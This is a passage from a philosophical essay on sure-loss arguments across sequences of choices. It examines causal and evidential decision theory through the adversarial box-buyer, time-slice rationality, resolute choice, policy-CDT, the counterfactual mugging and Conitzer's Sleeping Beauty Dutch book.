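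The bookie could make the same trades with one woman whose credence was 0.7 on Friday and 0.4 on Saturday. If her credence changed because she read a new forecast on Saturday, he could not have planned the trades without knowing the forecast in advance, and his profit would reflect no worse on her than the meteorologist's did on his customer. Philosophers who use Dutch books across time therefore look for losses that the agent herself could have foreseen. They have used such losses to argue that people should update by conditioning, and that people should defer to the credences they expect to have later. Bas van Fraassen called the second principle Reflection.

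But the couple could foresee their loss too. Each could know the other's opinion and the bookie's whole plan, and still have no reason to adopt the other's credence. The same can be true of one person on two days. A man who expects to be drunk tonight, and to feel sure then that he can drive, shouldn't start feeling sure of it now. The possibility of a sure loss shows that two sets of opinions differ, but we need a further argument to show that they ought to agree.

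Unlike this couple, the buyer in the opt-out case has the same opinions about the boxes on both days. He is more like the other married couple, in Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, who share their beliefs as well as their bank account. Even so, the wife pays to stop her husband from buying a box.

### Successive selves

Brian Hedden treats a person's relation to her later self as much like her relation to someone else. His "time-slice rationality", as Lenman describes it in *Reasons without Humans*, consists of two claims. The first is that all requirements of rationality concern what a person is like at a single time. The second is that a person's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role in her reasoning as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

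Hedden illustrates the consequences with Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to donate to his own side, whatever he does at the other age. But the two donations would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both, so his younger and older selves are in a prisoner's dilemma.

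On Hedden's view, neither donation is irrational. What a person ought to do depends on what he can decide to do now, and at 20 the nobleman can't decide what he will do at 60. He never had the option of making or avoiding the pair of donations, so he made no choice we can fault. He may lack a useful ability to control his later self, but that is a different failing from having the wrong preferences.

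Gallow gives a similar defence of the causalist who pays $60 to switch boxes. If she can't bind her later selves, they are like separate agents who can't coordinate, and a series of rational choices can ruin them all. Gallow calls this an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons" and accepts two consequences of the defence. Causalists who like Dutch book arguments across time must formulate them much more carefully. They must also give up Wells's argument against EDT, because in Gallow's case an evidentialist could end up with the same box as the causalist without paying the $60, and so be exactly $60 better off whatever the predictor did.

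### Selves who want the same thing

Schwarz agrees that a sequence of choices may turn out badly without any of them being irrational, but objects that such a sequence can't be a tragedy of the commons. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner $5 and costs each of the ten $1 in lost grazing. Each herder gains $4 by adding a cow, but if all of them add one, each ends up $5 worse off. A herder who cared only about the group's total wouldn't add a cow, because it would reduce that total by $5. The tragedy depends on each herder caring more about his own share than about the total.

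The nobleman's two selves want different things, but the agent who pays to switch boxes wants as much money as possible in total, both when she first asks for a box and when she switches. The buyer also has this aim on both Monday and Tuesday.

Shared aims might not protect a group from a sure loss if its members know different things. Rabinowicz tried to construct a Dutch book, the "Story of the Hats", against such a group. Its members have the same goals and initial credences, and know this about one another, but they receive different information and decide independently. Even a successful example of this kind would do little to defend the buyer's choices, though, because he has the same information about the boxes on both days. If two people want the same thing and know the same things, and one pays to stop the other from acting, it is natural to think that one of them has misjudged the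 act.

Oesterheld and Conitzer excuse a change of mind when an event between the choices explains it. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist who earlier wanted a contract binding him to take one box can cite the predictor's forecast as that event. An evidentialist facing transparent boxes can likewise cite seeing what was in them, so it would be hypocritical of her to condemn the causalist for changing his mind.

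The nobleman can point to the change in his politics, and Christensen's couple can point to their different opinions. The buyer has no similar change or disagreement between his two days to point to. A time-slice theorist may answer that he needs no excuse, because rationality doesn't require a person's attitudes on different days to fit together. But the critic objects to CDT's rule for evaluating present acts, which is the only reason the buyer values the purchase differently on the two days, and the time-slice view doesn't justify that rule.

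Oesterheld and Conitzer are cautious about what sequences of choices can show about a decision theory, and think philosophers need to do more work on the question. They point out that someone who ignored every such sequence would still have to answer the argument from the single offer.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

A more precise complaint is that the causalist can't carry out her own plans. Schwarz distinguishes several principles about carrying out plans, for agents who have stable desires and get no relevant information between choices. A plan specifies an act for each point of choice, and it is choosable if the agent could rationally pick it when choosing among whole plans. The verdicts on these principles depend on whether we assume permissive CDT, which allows any stable choice, or best-equilibrium CDT, which allows only the best of these.

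| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can carry out a choosable plan by choosing rationally at each step | Holds, with possible exceptions | Fails |
| After the first steps of a choosable plan, the rest of it is still choosable | Holds | Fails |

Permissive CDT satisfies the second principle because every way of continuing a plan was part of some plan the agent could have chosen at the start. If her plan was best on the assumption that she would follow it, no plan with the same beginning and a different ending was better. Once she has taken the first steps, she compares only the possible endings, so hers is still at least as good as the rest.

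For the first principle, she also has to compare each step with departing from the plan, and the value of departing depends on what she would do afterwards. Schwarz's proof works if she knows what she would do. It might fail if departing would lead to a choice between equally good options and she didn't know which she would take.

Best-equilibrium CDT violates the first principle in Newcomb Insurance with a coin, where an agent who decides one step at a time earns more by departing from the only choosable plan. She does better without control over the whole sequence because the predictor fills the opaque box when he foresees that she will take only that box. Schwarz proves that, apart from the possible exceptions to the first principle, best-equilibrium CDT violates it only where control over the whole plan would be a sign of having worse options.

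In Schwarz's counterexample to the second principle, an agent has two buttons, which she may press one after the other. A predictor she regards as infallible has wired them according to what he expects her to do.

| | Predicted first button only | Predicted anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

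Pressing both buttons is the only stable plan. An agent who planned to press only the first would expect $12, but would see that pressing neither would bring $15. An agent who planned to press only the second, or neither, would expect nothing and would see that pressing both would bring $10. So she plans to press both and presses the first. She can no longer press neither, and stopping there has become a stable choice. Stopping brings $12 and pressing the second as well brings $10, so under best-equilibrium CDT she abandons her plan.

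Nobody can make money from this inconsistency, since she leaves with $2 more than she planned. The buyer's case shows that the reverse is also possible. If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer has no stable plan on Monday, so neither principle applies to him. A version of CDT could therefore satisfy both principles and still let him pay the $0.20.

Schwarz thinks a causalist should reject the stronger principle that if a plan has the highest expected value at the start, each of its steps should still be best when the agent comes to it. Schwarz's reason is that a plan sometimes has the highest causal expectation only on the assumption that the agent won't follow it. For example, buying box 1 may be worth $0.50 to the buyer on Monday, but if he became sure that he would buy it, the value would fall to −$0.25.

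Gallow suggested in a comment that the switching case violates even the weaker principles. Every plan that involves paying to switch is causally dominated, so if any plan is permissible, it is one without switching. Yet CDT will require the agent to switch. Schwarz replied that she can't choose any of these plans, since none is stable, and can only remain undecided among them. If she can draw lots for her first box, she can choose the plan of drawing lots and keeping the box she draws. But if the predictor can foresee the draw, she should pay to switch once she learns which box she has drawn, whichever it is. If she doesn't learn the result, she should keep the box.

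Schwarz counted the result of the draw as new information, so the principles didn't strictly apply, but still found the case worrying. Gallow then proposed calling a plan permissible if an agent may choose it or end up following it through indecision. Schwarz granted that the second principle appears to fail on that reading.

### Choosing by whole plans

The buyer could avoid the sure loss by making a plan on Monday and sticking to it, even if he would choose differently on a fresh look on Tuesday. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A buyer who resolves to refuse both offers keeps his money, although on Tuesday CDT still values one of the boxes at $0.50 or more.

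Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can be resolute. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational person can. Some rest on the rationality of not reconsidering a decision, and others on the benefits of a way of deliberating that sometimes leads people to act against their preferences. Gustafsson argues that resoluteness fails as a defence against money pumps once its supporters spell it out in detail. Gallow points out that causalists disagree among themselves on the question, as do evidentialists. Members of either camp may hold that rationality requires people to stick to their plans, and anyone who holds this avoids objections of this kind.

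Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of causal decision theory, "policy-CDT", in which an agent does on Tuesday whatever she would have bound herself to do on Monday. In every state, declining both offers leaves her $0.20 better off than paying, so policy-CDT never recommends the payment and she avoids the sure loss.

The buyer still spends his dollar, because by his Monday credences the plan to buy a box is worth more than the plan to decline. He now loses $0.25 on average, five cents more than the sure loss he has avoided. Policy-CDT also makes no difference to the single offer, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, because that offer involves only one choice.

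He would decline if he evaluated his plans from a time before the seller made her prediction. His plan could then influence what she put in the boxes, so planning to buy would be worth −$0.25 and planning to decline would be worth nothing. But in Newcomb's problem, evaluating plans from before the prediction would lead him to take one box. If he instead evaluated his plans from after the prediction, he would still take both boxes, but the seller could still exploit him.

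Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the choice of starting point can have awkward consequences. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If she follows policy-CDT and evaluates plans from just before her first decision, she will take one box, because on Thursday she could still influence the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would have come on Saturday, and she would have taken both boxes. Few causalists will accept that an earlier decision about a peppermint should make this difference. In McClennen's terms, policy-CDT violates separability, the principle that what an agent should do now doesn't depend on which decisions she faced before.

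The married couple is a further problem for policy-CDT. If the wife decides on Monday and her husband on Tuesday, each has only one decision to make, so evaluating each person's plans separately changes nothing. She still pays the $0.20, and the couple takes the same sure loss from their joint account. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know how policy-CDT should apply to this case.

Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory removes the dependence on peppermints by having the agent always act on the plan she would have bound herself to at the outset, given the credences she had then. Meacham used the theory, which has a causal and an evidential version, to answer the claim that every decision rule leads to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves. A causalist who adopted it would decline the adversarial offer, but would take one box in Newcomb's problem whenever the prediction came after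 her starting point.

Such a theory also requires some strange payments. In a puzzle known as the counterfactual mugging, a man tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, provided he has predicted that she would have paid on heads. Suppose he always predicts correctly. Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

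so she should follow it even after she has seen the coin land heads. She then gives up $100 and knows that she will get nothing for it. The plan isn't a sure loss, because tails would have made her rich, but she loses the money in every state that she still considers possible. For someone who adopted the theory to stop herself from giving money away, this is an uncomfortable result.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni raises a more basic objection, which is that sometimes there was never an earlier self who could have wanted to bind the later one. People have cited sure losses across time to support views about what to believe on finding that one exists, but nobody made plans before knowing whether she would exist. DiGiovanni also worries that people mistake intentions for commitments. Someone who could still have decided otherwise hasn't gained the benefits of having bound herself.

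### Whether rival theories escape

If every plausible theory had the same problem, the sequences would give no reason to prefer one of CDT's rivals. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) supports part of this reply by showing that theories that satisfy two attractive postulates share the inconsistency of CDT and EDT. One can respond by giving up a postulate, rejecting the critics' assumptions about what agents know, or accepting that a good theory may be inconsistent over time.

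This helps the causalist against the general charge of inconsistency. It helps less against the opt-out case, since the two-button example shows that an agent can abandon her plan without loss. The critic can still object to the particular inconsistency that makes the buyer pay. Weatherson warns against reading too much into poor results of any kind, because almost any theory does better on average than almost any other in some case. Cases where the agent could have avoided a sure loss for free are harder to find, but followers of EDT can face them too.

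Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructed a sure loss for evidential decision theorists six years before the paper with Oesterheld against CDT. The case is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of each waking. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, and "thirders" say it should be 1/3.

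Conitzer reports that Rachael Briggs proved that neither halfers who follow EDT nor thirders who follow CDT are open to a Dutch book in this problem. The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. In Conitzer's variant, which drops that assumption, Beauty wakes on both days, and two coins determine the colour of her room. The first coin makes the room white or black on Monday, and the second makes it either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour on Tuesday.

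On Sunday a bookie sells her a bet for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite". If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land:

| | Second coin "grey" | Second coin "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
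| Total | −2 | −2 |

She accepts Sunday's bet under either theory, because it pays 21 on average and costs 20. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely, so she has a credence of 2/3 in "opposite". For a follower of CDT the new bet is worth

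2/3 × 33 − 24 = −2

and she refuses it. A follower of EDT treats accepting it as evidence that she also accepts in black rooms, since nothing but the colour is different. If the coin landed "opposite", she therefore expects to gain 9 twice, and the bet is worth

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

She accepts, and she would do the same in a black room.

Conitzer traces her mistake to a biased sample. When she considers what she does in black rooms, the white walls have already ruled out the one case in which accepting there loses money, a black Monday followed by a grey Tuesday. On Sunday she would have seen that accepting the later bets costs her 3 on average:

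0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3

So if the bookie offered on Sunday to cancel them for 2, she would pay, although she could refuse them for free. This payment is the evidentialist's counterpart to the buyer's $0.20, and the case doesn't require a predictor.

The bookie has no unfair advantage. He could sleep through the experiment and lose his memory as she does, and she could know his whole strategy in advance. An evidentialist might resist the argument by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer replies with a version in which a brain examination has shown her that the colour of a room does not influence how she decides. The argument also works if she is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

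Other pairings of belief and decision theory are more disputed. According to *Operationalizing FDT*, an EDT follower who updates as a thirder does counts the extra waking twice in the original puzzle, once in her credence and once in the number of bets she expects to make, so she is willing to bet on tails at odds of 4 to 1. Zhang (2026) argues in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* that CDT is the wrong theory for the puzzle, and that thirders are therefore open to a Dutch book.

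Memory loss isn't essential to Conitzer's argument. Suppose there are two Beauties with a joint account. One wakes in the white room and the other in the black room, and they think so much alike that each expects the other to choose as she does. If both follow EDT, a pair of bookies can inflict the same sure loss on them. Conitzer is more hesitant about what this version shows, since rational people in a prisoner's dilemma can also do badly as a group. But the two Beauties, unlike the prisoners, have exactly the same aims. Schwarz makes the same point about the causalist's successive selves.

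Beauty's bets should therefore worry an evidentialist who takes the buyer's payment as proof against CDT. Conitzer calls the bets a serious blow to EDT, but says its supporters might fall back on a restricted version. The argument applies where one choice is evidence about similar choices by the same person or someone like her, and doesn't seem to apply where a choice is evidence about something else, such as a prediction. An evidentialist who could state that restriction coherently would still decline the adversarial offer, but Conitzer isn't sure that anyone can state it coherently.
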